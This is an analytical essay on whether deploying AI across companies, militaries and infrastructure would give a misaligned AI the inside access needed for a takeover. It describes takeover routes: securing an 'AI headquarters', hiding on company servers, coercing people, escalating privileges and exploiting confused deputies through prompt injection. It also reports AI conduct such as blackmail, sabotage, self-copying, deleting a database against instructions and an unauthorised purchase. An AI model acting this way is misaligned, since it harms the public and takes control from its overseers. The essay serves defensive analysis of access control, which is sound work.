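# Does deploying AI throughout society give it the access needed for a takeover?

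## The argument that AI would start from the inside

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over decisive parts of society, against human wishes and despite human resistance. The worry usually rests on misalignment: an AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, reduce the standard picture to three steps. People develop superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned and seeks power, and it seizes power for itself. (They set beside it a very similar picture in which a small group of people controls the AI and it seizes power for them. That would be a coup by humans, and the word "takeover" as defined above leaves it out.)

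Accidents do not count as takeover attempts either. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* counts an AI as attempting takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover, and only if it estimates that the attempt has a realistic chance of success. A faulty trading program that crashes a market does not meet this definition, however much damage it does. The condition about realistic odds also matters for monitoring, because an AI that met it would have reason to behave well until its position improved.

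An AI attempting a takeover might start in a laboratory and still need to gain access to every company, utility and army, or it might already be running in all of them because people installed it there. Several writers expect the second case. One can argue from this that a takeover would come without the warning that an attempt to get in from outside would give.

### Conquest and its approach phase

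No AI has ever taken over a society, so writers look to human history for cases in which a small party came to rule a large one. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three from the early sixteenth century, in which the conquistadors won without a god-like advantage in intelligence or technology. Kokotajlo was arguing against a simple model, described in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, in which an AI appears in a laboratory with very little money and few other resources, and so would need such an advantage to outmatch the rest of the world combined.

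Kokotajlo concludes from the campaigns of three conquerors that conquest works by gradual gains, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatan in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. On the march inland he fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Incas let him come near their emperor because he promised peace, useful information and gifts, and at the meeting he ambushed the emperor and took him hostage. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had conquered strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European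 soldiers. Kokotajlo is not a historian and offers the cases only as suggestive, though he later read three long histories of the subject and kept his conclusion.

In the approach phase of a conquest, the conqueror arrives, scouts, makes alliances and enters, but does not yet hold anything important. This is a good time for the defender to notice and respond, because the conqueror is still weak. Cortés and Pizarro, for example, both came close to starving. But an approach phase does not guarantee a successful defense. The Inca emperor knew that Pizarro was coming and had forces nearby, but he misjudged what 168 men would dare to do.

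The journalist Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic about takeover who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has given the most concrete account of what an approach phase would look like for an AI. Conquest takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, he writes, and a "rogue AI would start out without control of any of these physical resources". In the discussion under his article he granted the AI a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do next. Almost everywhere in the developed world, he argued, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out that they were building killer robots, and some would report it. A deserted Pacific island would need a port and an airport before the first factory, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret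 workshops could produce small arms, but a global war also takes heavy equipment. Lee thinks somebody would notice and stop the project long before it became a global threat.

### The four premises

An AI that people had already installed in a port, a factory and an army would not need permission to get in. An invented example can introduce the computer security terms needed to state this idea precisely.

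Suppose an electricity company sets up an AI agent, an AI model that can take a series of actions through software tools as well as answer questions, to pay its suppliers. The company connects the agent to a payment tool. The tool is an affordance, meaning a resource or channel through which an AI system could affect the world. The company then grants the agent a permission, which is an authorisation to take a particular action through an affordance. In this case, the agent may pay any approved invoice below a set amount. If the company follows the rule of least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its task requires, so it gets none over the switches in the substations. The company may also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. If the agent finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to raise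 its own payment limit, it has gained a permission that nobody granted, which is called privilege escalation.

An agent's authority can extend beyond its permissions, because it includes everything the agent can cause, directly or through people and programs that act on its outputs. If the company's accountants pay whatever the agent recommends, the agent can also move the company's money. One reader answered Lee with a larger example. Workers in an Amazon fulfilment centre take items off shelves and pack them as the software directs, so an AI that controlled the software could send any product anywhere without the workers realising anything was wrong.

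With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Deployment: before any AI is able to take over, AI of that kind will already run in important systems.
2. Access: an AI running in a system has access to what matters in it.
3. Control: enough such access amounts to control, or soon becomes it.
4. No warning: a takeover would therefore have no approach phase.

The deployment premise is that AI will be deeply deployed before any AI could take over. Deep deployment means that AI runs in many important organisations, in roles where its outputs change what those organisations do. A chatbot in every office would not be enough. The access premise is about what AI can reach from inside these organisations. Running inside an organisation doesn't guarantee access to the systems it controls. For example, the invoice agent runs inside an electricity company but has no permission to touch the grid.

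In the third premise, control means the ability to set goals for a system and reliably achieve them, even when others resist. This is much more than the ability to act in the system or damage it. The premise could mean that access amounts to control from the first day, which would leave the defender no time to respond, or that access grows into control. In the second case, the "therefore" in the fourth premise holds only if the growth is too quick or too well hidden for anyone to respond in time.

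### Who holds versions of it

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined an AI vastly more intelligent than people that could out-plan them and invent overpowering weapons. Karnofsky thinks AIs of roughly human ability would also be dangerous, because they could win through numbers and resources. He sets aside the question of motive, supposes that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks what would happen.

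Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that human-level AI would need. By these figures, training such a system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. Whoever had enough computing power to train the system could then use the same amount to run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky says this would be something like 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and do research that made each copy cheaper to run. He calls the example simplified, and the inputs are rough. The estimate also covers only the number of workers, not what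 they would have access to.

Karnofsky expects companies to deploy AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, until AIs take part in high-level business decisions and perhaps operate cars, robots and military drones. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well as their numbers and role grow. People occasionally catch one stealing, lying or exploiting a security hole, but they keep using AI.

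But he does not think this position already gives the AIs control. If the plan became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", his term for property where they can run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment without the risk of being shut down. They might persuade or threaten people into renting it for them, or exploit security holes to house it on a company's servers while the servers seemed to be working for the company. If AIs already operated many drones, defending territory could be easy.

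Karnofsky also holds only a weaker form of the fourth premise. He guesses that there would be some warning signs, but doubts that people could act on them in time. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks, then quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. He does not strictly need the first premise either. He thinks that the situation would in many ways be worse if people ran only a few human-level AIs, because one that hacked into enough servers to copy itself would face little competition for the world's remaining computing power. So if the deployment premise is false, the argument that AI would start from the inside fails, but this does not show that a takeover is impossible.

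*Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay credited to Duncan Sabien in the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further. MIRI is a research organisation that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, AI that substantially outstrips people in all intellectual capacities. The essay belongs to a series in which authors at MIRI speak for themselves and not for the institute. Sabien expects superintelligent systems to end up in control of important parts of the economy and infrastructure without any hostile act, because people will "hand over the keys" to whatever AI performs best.

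That sentence covers deployment, access and control together, but Sabien qualifies it in two ways. He says the AIs might use what they have been handed only to build their own power supplies and supply chains, beyond human supervision, which is close to the headquarters Karnofsky describes. He also says there may be a short period in which people could take back what they handed over, although he expects them to miss it. Ngo's (2024) scenario in *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* also starts from the inside, with human-level AI already deployed across society and helping with a wide range of tasks.

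Few writers explicitly contrast this picture with that of a conqueror arriving from outside. Sabien comes closest when he writes that powerful AIs "will not need to seize control of important systems". Karnofsky uses both pictures. He describes a civil war, in which the rebels live in the country from the start, but he also asks readers to imagine a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the Internet. Even Kokotajlo, who uses the example of conquistadors arriving by sea, suggests picturing a war between humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the side with the advisers wins and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.

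Neither Karnofsky nor Sabien asserts all four premises as listed. The conclusion that a takeover would have no approach phase follows only from combining their claims and reading each in its strongest form.

### Where critics attack it

Lee objects to the deployment premise, arguing that people should keep AI out of weapons and other key infrastructure. But he finds it plausible that if people put AI in charge of everything, they would be in trouble once it turned on them.

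One objection to the access premise is that an organisation can use ordinary security practices, such as least privilege and sandboxing, to run an AI while keeping it away from whatever matters most.

Three objections concern whether an AI with access could gain control. People may be able to prevent this by monitoring an agent and requiring human approval for its important actions. If monitoring fails, they could still shut down the servers, and an AI that others can switch off does not reliably achieve its goals against resistance. Many companies and governments will also have their own AIs, and this balance of power might stop any one system from overpowering the rest.

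Lee's point about factories and permits counters the claim of no warning for any AI that still has to build up a military force. An AI already inside might face a similar problem in software. If its permissions fall short of what a takeover requires, it has to escalate its privileges first, and defenders may be able to detect the attempts.

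## How deeply AI is deployed now

The deployment premise is a prediction that AI will be deeply deployed before any AI is able to take over. Figures on present use cannot settle it, because they describe today's systems, not the more capable ones the premise is about. But they show how far deployment has gone and where people have deployed each kind of AI.

### Breadth, role and criticality

How deeply AI is deployed depends on breadth, role and criticality. Breadth is how many organisations and people use AI. Role is whether the AI advises, acts after a person approves, or acts alone. Criticality is what would stop working if the AI failed.

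A system can score high on one measure and low on the others. GenAI.mil, a portal that offers US military staff commercial AI models, had 1.1 million users by early 2026. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the users who praised it liked it for writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages. An agent that tidies one sales team's customer records every night has a bigger role because it acts alone, but few people would notice if it stopped.

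*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI in critical infrastructure, gives a hypothetical example in which AI has a modest role in a highly critical system. The organization that runs an electricity transmission grid uses an AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance, but the assistant only advises. An attacker corrupts one of its sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure.

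The premise needs high scores on all three measures in the same places. Most published figures cover only breadth.

### Companies

The highest figures for how widely organisations use AI come from Nudge Security, a company that monitors which AI tools its customers' employees use. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* summarises Nudge's 2026 report, which draws on data that its software collects automatically. Nudge found OpenAI's products in 96.9% of the organisations it observed and Anthropic's in 94.5%, so at least 91% had both.

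Nudge, which produced the report, is a security company and benefits if readers conclude that AI is everywhere and that nobody is monitoring it. The data cover only Nudge's customers, which excludes every organisation that has not hired it to look for such tools, including those that hardly use cloud software. The presence of a product also doesn't show whether one employee uses it or the whole company depends on it.

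Fewer organisations connect AI to their other systems than use it at all. Nudge found that 74% of organisations had at least one integration with Anthropic and 67% had at least one with OpenAI. An integration is a standing link between an AI product and another business system, and most of these links let an AI tool read an employee's email, files, code or messages. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, which might save a company a good deal of work but probably do not run it. About 44% of these organisations had more than ten.

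The best available evidence on what agents do inside companies is a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice. In January 2026, 228 IT and security professionals answered it online. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 67% of their organisations used agents to automate tasks, 52% to retrieve data or do research, 50% to write code or help developers, 50% for security or monitoring, and 41% for infrastructure or IT operations. The infrastructure figure matters most for the premise, because the rest of a company depends on its servers and networks.

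Aembit, a company that sells access management for AI agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The sample leaves out organisations with no IT or security staff, as well as the managers who use the agents' work. Even if the Alliance had drawn its 228 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 41% would be about six percentage points. The answers are also slightly inconsistent, because 18% said their organisation used no agents but only 15% said it had none in production, and the second figure should be at least as high as the first.

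A respondent who says their company has an infrastructure agent might mean one that restarts servers by itself or one that drafts a report about them. The survey's question about high-impact or sensitive actions comes closer to measuring an agent's role. 53% said that a person approves or reviews such actions, 59% said that policies restrict them, and 39% chose "logging and post-action monitoring only". Respondents could give more than one answer, so these groups can overlap, but the results suggest that in a fair number of companies an agent can take a sensitive action and people look at it afterwards.

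Respondents expected the agents to become more important to their organisations, with 54% predicting that they would be very important within a year and another 19% that they would be critical. These are forecasts by people whose job is to think about the risks of such systems, and those who chose "critical" may not have meant that their company would stop without the agents.

### The armed forces

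*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research, collects evidence about military and government use of AI. Apollo tests AI models for deception, and one co-author is at the AI Policy Network. The memo reports that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks, that the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, has reached over 1.3 million users, and that agents built by staff on the portal may handle the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

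The War Department (the current name of the US Department of Defense) said in a press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil in its first five months. That count includes anyone who tried the portal even once. Later figures are higher. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reported 1.5 million AI users in May, up from about 80,000 a year earlier. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

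Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from a senior official. The number of people who have ever used a platform cannot be smaller than the number who use it in one week, so either Mazol's figure was out of date or the officials counted differently. The counts of agents are just as imprecise. The department claimed "hundreds of thousands" in its press release, while Harper cites a senior official who put the number at 100,000 earlier in the year. All these figures come from officials who want to show that adoption is succeeding.

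The official sources give less support to the claim about classified networks. The press release that Pistillo and colleagues cite announces agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on networks at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to secret, and Impact Level 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was not clear how the department would use the tools. In September Mazol still described putting frontier models, the most capable available, on the secret and top-secret networks as a future step. The release documents a plan, though some models may well run on these networks already.

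Pistillo and colleagues cite press and research reports of some uses that are more critical than anything on GenAI.mil. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly uses limited-release models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems, and the military reportedly uses systems with embedded AI to identify and rank targets during live operations. Even if officers still decide whether to strike and the system only advises them, people may die if it is wrong. The department also wants to expand such uses. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described AI for warfighting systems as the department's main focus, ahead of intelligence and office work.

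Pistillo and colleagues argue from these deployments that the government should treat deployed AI as an insider. In their summary of US policy, an insider risk arises when someone with authorised access takes actions that can damage national security, whether or not they mean to. An AI model can fit this description without any hostile goal. To show that models can take such actions, they cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail and sabotage, tried to copy themselves out of their developers' systems, and covertly tried to use restricted tools. But most insider programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover AI. Pistillo and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, further control measures and adversarial testing, which is Apollo's own line of work.

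They concede that a model that misbehaves in a laboratory test designed to provoke it might not misbehave once deployed, and they know of only occasional anomalous behaviour outside the laboratory. Their human examples also fit espionage and sabotage better than takeover. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, and Robert Hanssen, a senior official at the FBI, both misused the access their employers gave them, but neither gained control of his agency. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, came closest to seizing control when he denied the city administrative control over parts of its network.

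Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human ones. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer make a similar case in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, but they point out one large difference, which is that most AIs can do little to physical objects directly. To sabotage a power station, an AI would have to work through something else, such as the station's control system.

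### Power, water, finance and telecoms

A power or water company usually has two kinds of computer systems. Information technology handles email, billing and planning, while operational technology runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. In 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing an industrial company's networks into levels.

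| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and the devices that move equipment | Data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance load or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Predictive models that warn operators of early signs of a fault |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
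| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes; analysis of operational data; threat detection |

The guidance describes predictive models as typical of levels 0 to 3 and large language models, which power chatbots and most current agents, as typical of levels 4 and 5. The language models may work on data that the company has exported from the control network, in which case an agent can read about the pumps but can't control them.

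This division matters because narrow control software does not count towards the premise. Engineers have long used statistical models and fixed automation routines in infrastructure. A small model on a controller turns sensor readings into a classification or a warning. It cannot make plans, so it cannot plan a takeover, even if many homes depend on it. A general-purpose agent might be able to, but in the pattern the agencies describe, it usually runs in the business network, away from the equipment. Counting both as "AI in the power grid" wrongly implies that a single system has both the control software's critical role and the agent's abilities.

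The separation is incomplete. The agencies mention AI that recommends actions to operators at level 3, and they list autonomous defence of business and control networks among the functions at levels 4 and 5. Software that defends a control network on its own presumably needs some power to act there. The agencies' table also mixes established uses with potential ones, and they did not count how many plants follow the pattern.

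Thapa and colleagues cover more sectors, including finance and communications as well as energy and water. They screened 250 sources and kept 226. They write that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting generative AI and agents faster than they are learning to check them. The defensive uses they list include sorting security alerts, summarising incidents, deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first and training operators. Most of these uses provide advice or preparation for human decisions.

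They do not claim to know how common any of these uses are, and they describe the public evidence as uneven across sectors. Of their sources, 157 address what AI can do for attackers and defenders, 40 address who keeps control of an AI-assisted system, and only 23 address how failures spread from one system to another. (A source can count towards more than one topic.) So the literature covers hackers' use of AI more fully than utilities' use of it. Official records could also undercount how much AI is used, because employees troubleshoot or write code with public chatbots without telling anyone, a practice known as shadow AI.

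Finance and telecoms may be more exposed than power and water because bank payments and telephone call routing run largely on software, without physical equipment such as pumps or turbines. This makes it harder to separate the business network from the service itself. An agent for IT operations, which 41% of the Cloud Security Alliance's survey respondents reported, could therefore be close to the systems that deliver the service. This is an inference from how such companies work, and neither the review nor the survey shows how many banks or telephone companies have given an agent that position.

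### One model, many separate agents

A model used at many companies is different from a single agent with access to them all, so Nudge's figures don't necessarily mean that two AIs already have access to nearly every company.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and an instance is one running copy of the model. A bank and a water company that use the same model run separate instances with the same weights. Each instance can act only through credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that it was given or has stolen. The bank's instance has no password for the water company's systems, and by default it cannot see what the water company's instance is doing.

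The weights still matter, because every instance has the same flaws. Thapa and colleagues warn of "common-mode exposure", in which a single compromised model or update affects many otherwise unconnected organisations. If a widely used model were misaligned, every organisation using it would have a similar would-be insider at once. To act together, these insiders would have to communicate or each work out the same plan and starting time. In the scenario described earlier, Karnofsky simply assumes that the AIs coordinate.

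Within a single organisation, the separation is often weak. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 36% of respondents said that agents get their own dedicated identities, 43% said that agents use shared accounts, and 31% said that agents act under a human user's identity. Some respondents gave more than one answer. Nudge also found that agents often run on the credentials of the employee who built them. An agent built by a sales manager can then access whatever the manager can, which may be more than its task requires.

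A single supplier can also hold access to many companies. Hundreds of companies had given Drift, an AI chat tool, tokens to access their Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. In 2025 attackers stole those tokens and used them to take data from the companies. An agent with full access to such a supplier's systems would come much closer to having access everywhere than thousands of instances that merely share weights.

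### How far the premise holds

The best-supported part of the premise is that AI is widely deployed. Almost every organisation among Nudge's customers has at least one of the leading developers' products, and more than half of the US military's personnel have used GenAI.mil. These samples leave out much of the world, but they clearly point to wide deployment.

The evidence that AI plays a critical role is mixed. Agents act in many companies, often with a person approving the sensitive steps, and the best-documented military use is still mostly office work. The evidence is weakest in the areas that would matter most for a takeover. In power and water, general-purpose AI usually runs in the business network, and the plan to put frontier models on secret military networks was apparently not complete in September 2026. In IT operations, cyber work and targeting, however, AI already performs or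 informs very important work.

The premise would be closer to true if companies let agents issue commands in control networks, if they stopped asking people to approve sensitive actions, or if armed forces moved from models that rank targets to agents that direct weapons. Competition gives them reasons to do all of this, but a shortage of computing power may slow them down. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that "AI is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because the department and the industry do not have the capacity to run it all.

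The premise could be true even if none of these deployments went any further, because an AI capable of takeover could inherit, in a single update, the access that people had given to weaker models. In August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini, so the new models reached existing users without a new rollout. A company can likewise replace the model behind an agent and leave the agent's credentials unchanged. But if an AI capable of takeover appeared first inside its developer and acted before any customer received it, the premise would be false, however widely people had deployed older models.

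## What permissions and sandboxes limit, and what they leave open

Long before AI agents existed, organisations had to run programs and admit users they did not fully trust, and computer security developed methods to limit what those programs and users could access. The same methods can keep an AI away from most of an organisation's systems. The access premise, which says that an AI running in a system has access to what matters in it, is therefore not always true. But these methods do much less to limit what people and other programs do with the AI's output.

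### Why an AI needs both an affordance and a permission

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, offers a framework for judging an AI's access and reducing the risk that people lose control of AI. Researchers have not agreed on which abilities make an AI dangerous, so the framework sets abilities aside and covers three things that people can decide: the AI's deployment context, affordances and permissions.

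An AI's deployment context is its purpose and the environment it runs in. An army might use one AI to transcribe archived documents and another in its targeting system. Both run in the same environment, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction would probably cause severe harm and, because of complexity or a lack of time, would be likely to spread before people could stop it. Their examples come from critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

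Posting on a social media site illustrates the difference between affordances and permissions. An AI needs both the ability to open the site, which is an affordance, and permission to post. With only the ability to open the site, it can read but not post, and with only the permission, it can do nothing there.

Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task needs each affordance, working out every action the affordance would make possible, and then using permissions to block as many harmful actions as feasible. For instance, an AI could use a tool for creating cloud accounts and managing credentials to give itself computing power or raise its own privileges.

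The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by a large international group of experts, uses the framework in its section on loss of control and credits Stix and colleagues for it. It calls the three factors criticality, access and permissions, with "access" meaning what Stix and colleagues call affordances. In the access premise the word covers more, since access there requires both a channel to something and permission to use that channel. In the report's example, an AI with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy model weights out, which a customer service chatbot lacks.

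So the access premise is false if read literally. The chatbot and the cloud agent may run inside the same company, but people decide what each can do there separately from deciding to install it. A defender of the premise could reply that people will make these decisions carelessly, or that the limits they set will not hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for this reply, because one of its conditions for a loss of control is that people deploy AI where it has, or can gain, the access it needs to cause harm.

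### Rules that a model can ignore

The social media example does not specify what stops the AI from posting. If the AI has a read-only account, the site will reject any post it sends. If the owner has only written "do not post" in the AI's instructions, the site will accept the post, so the limit holds only if the AI complies. People might describe both as a missing permission, but only the read-only account enforces the limit from outside the model.

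Stix and colleagues mention two incidents in which an AI system acted against its instructions or training. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database although its user had told it not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. Both systems had the means to act, and nothing outside the model blocked them. Stix and colleagues consider both incidents too small and too easy to contain to count as a loss of control.

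Limits can be enforced from outside a language model because the model does not act on the world directly. It produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, and a surrounding program called a harness reads the request and carries it out. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno) lists executing these tool calls and enforcing security boundaries among the harness's functions. Either the harness or the system that receives the request can refuse it, for example because the agent's credential does not cover the action. The model can repeat or reword the request, but it can't make a prohibited payment just by ignoring the rule.

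Engineers need such refusals even when nobody suspects an agent of bad intentions. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that Microsoft uses to run its cloud network. The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set because the models hallucinated abilities they did not have. Malik and colleagues concluded that the system must deny anything not explicitly allowed.

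The difference between relying on an AI's obedience and limiting it from outside matters even more for a takeover. A company that relies on obedience assumes that the AI is not misaligned. An outside limit works the same way whatever the AI's goals are, unless the AI finds a flaw in it.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

The standard rule for limiting a program from outside is least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The rule limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which leaves fewer opportunities for misuse. People can apply it without knowing why a program might misbehave, so it suits AI models, whose behaviour nobody can fully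 predict.

Permissions can be fine-grained. Malik and colleagues check each request at five levels: the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values the agent supplies, and the circumstances. An agent might be allowed to use the service that maps the network but not the one that connects to devices. Within the mapping service, it might be allowed to look up a device but not change its settings. Further rules might restrict it to certain data centres, or to ten devices during an active incident. Malik and colleagues found that coarser rules were not enough, because an agent allowed to query any device could map the entire network.

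The difficult part of limiting an agent's permissions is deciding which ones its job requires. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so an engineer can list the permissions it needs. People use agents partly for tasks that nobody described in advance, so somebody has to guess which permissions those tasks will require. If the guess is too narrow, the agent gets stuck, and the easiest fix is to grant it more permissions. Stix and colleagues concede that restricting an AI's permissions also limits how useful it can be.

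Sandboxes involve the same trade-off. Suppose a company runs a coding agent on an isolated virtual machine with a copy of its code, no passwords and no network connection. If the agent deletes every file, the company loses only a copy. But the agent may need to download software packages, which requires some internet access. And unless the company decides not to use the new code, somebody will eventually run it on the company's own systems, where it will have whatever permissions the company's programs have.

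Malik and colleagues reject two common approaches to agent security. The first is a read-only sandbox, where an agent may diagnose a network fault but can't repair it. The second gives the agent the same privileges as the person it works for, so a malfunction could do as much damage as that person could. Sandboxes can also fail to contain agents, as some did in 2026 when agents got out of their test environments.

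### Authority without permission

The coding agent can affect the company's systems without having any permissions on them, because its code will run there. The strongest objection to relying on permissions is that an agent's authority often extends beyond them, because it includes what others do with the agent's output. The distinction between permission and authority comes from capability security, an approach to access control in which a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) credits the computer scientist Mark Miller with developing this approach into a unified theory of how to combine programs securely.

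Suppose a water utility gives an agent permission to read its pump sensors and write the maintenance schedule. The agent has no credentials for the pump controls, and the utility enforces this from outside the model. Anyone who reviewed the agent's permissions would conclude that it can't switch off a pump. But the technicians follow the schedule without checking it and take each pump offline on the day it is scheduled for service, so the agent decides which pumps go offline and when.

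Suppose that each district has two pumps, either of which can supply the whole district, and that the schedule can take one or both offline on any day. The utility then adds a separate rule that the dispatch office never sends a technician to take one pump offline while the district's other pump is already off. The agent can still read the same sensors and write anything in the schedule, so its permissions are unchanged. But its authority has shrunk, because it can no longer cut off a district's water by scheduling both pumps to be offline at once.

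The agent can still do harm with the authority it has. If the sensors show that the second pump is about to fail, the agent could schedule the first for service that day. It could also leave a pump off the schedule until it breaks. The utility can write rules for these cases too, but only if someone thinks of them first.

The example gives the access premise some support, since an AI with no permissions over critical equipment may still affect whether it runs. But this authority depends on the technicians' habits, and the utility can remove most of it without changing the agent, for instance by having an engineer approve the schedule. The agent's authority is also narrower than an operator's, because it can get a pump switched off but cannot run one at a dangerous speed.

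### Confused deputies

The technicians follow the agent's schedule because that is their job. A program can also let someone use its permissions by mistake. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in an article about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the case. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file in that directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing file with the debugging output.

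*Proof-of-Continuity* defines a confused deputy by four conditions.

1. The user lacks permission for some action.
2. The deputy has that permission.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. The deputy performs the action as a consequence.

The definition doesn't require anyone to be confused. With the agent in the user's role, the water utility's technicians meet all four conditions, even though they are doing exactly what the utility told them to do. The same structure can therefore be a security flaw or ordinary delegation, and a reviewer can't tell which from a permission list.

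Most writing on AI agents treats the agent as the deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no permission to see them, but the agent can read the personnel database for its administrative work. If the agent answers, it uses its own permissions when it should have used the employee's. Training may be part of the cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

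*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer path, in which the request comes from a stranger. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages asks for a payment. The agent forwards this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user had only asked it to read. The payment system accepts the order because the finance agent has a valid credential, and it has no way to trace the order back to the stranger's email.

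In both examples, people exploit an agent. In a takeover, a misaligned agent would do the exploiting, by sending requests to people and programs that have the permissions it lacks. The finance agent would be just as easy to fool if the first agent had made up the payment itself.

Capability security offers a partial remedy by sending the permission with the request. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) cites earlier work on how this helps avoid confused deputies. In Hardy's case, the user would have handed the compiler a token for the output file instead of a file name. The user would have had no token for the billing file, so the compiler could not have overwritten it on the user's behalf.

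*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes giving agents tokens that specify the resource, the allowed operation, any limits on amounts, an expiry date and whether the holder may pass them on. An agent that delegates a task could narrow the permissions it passes on, but not expand them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* limits a whole chain of delegation to the permissions that everyone in the chain shares. The salary request would then fail, because the employee is in the chain and can't see salaries.

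These designs would have stopped the invoice payment if every program in the chain had enforced them. They would not help the water utility, where technicians act on their own permissions and no software checks their actions against what the agent was allowed to do.

### Reach through other agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives two reasons why least privilege is insufficient for agents. The first is gatekeeping. An agent that processes access requests may be unable to open a confidential file but able to approve somebody else's request to open it. An ordinary permission review might miss this because the agent itself has no access to the file. The second is composition. What an agent can bring about also depends on the permissions of the other agents it can influence. Each permission may look harmless by itself, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will miss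 their combined effect.

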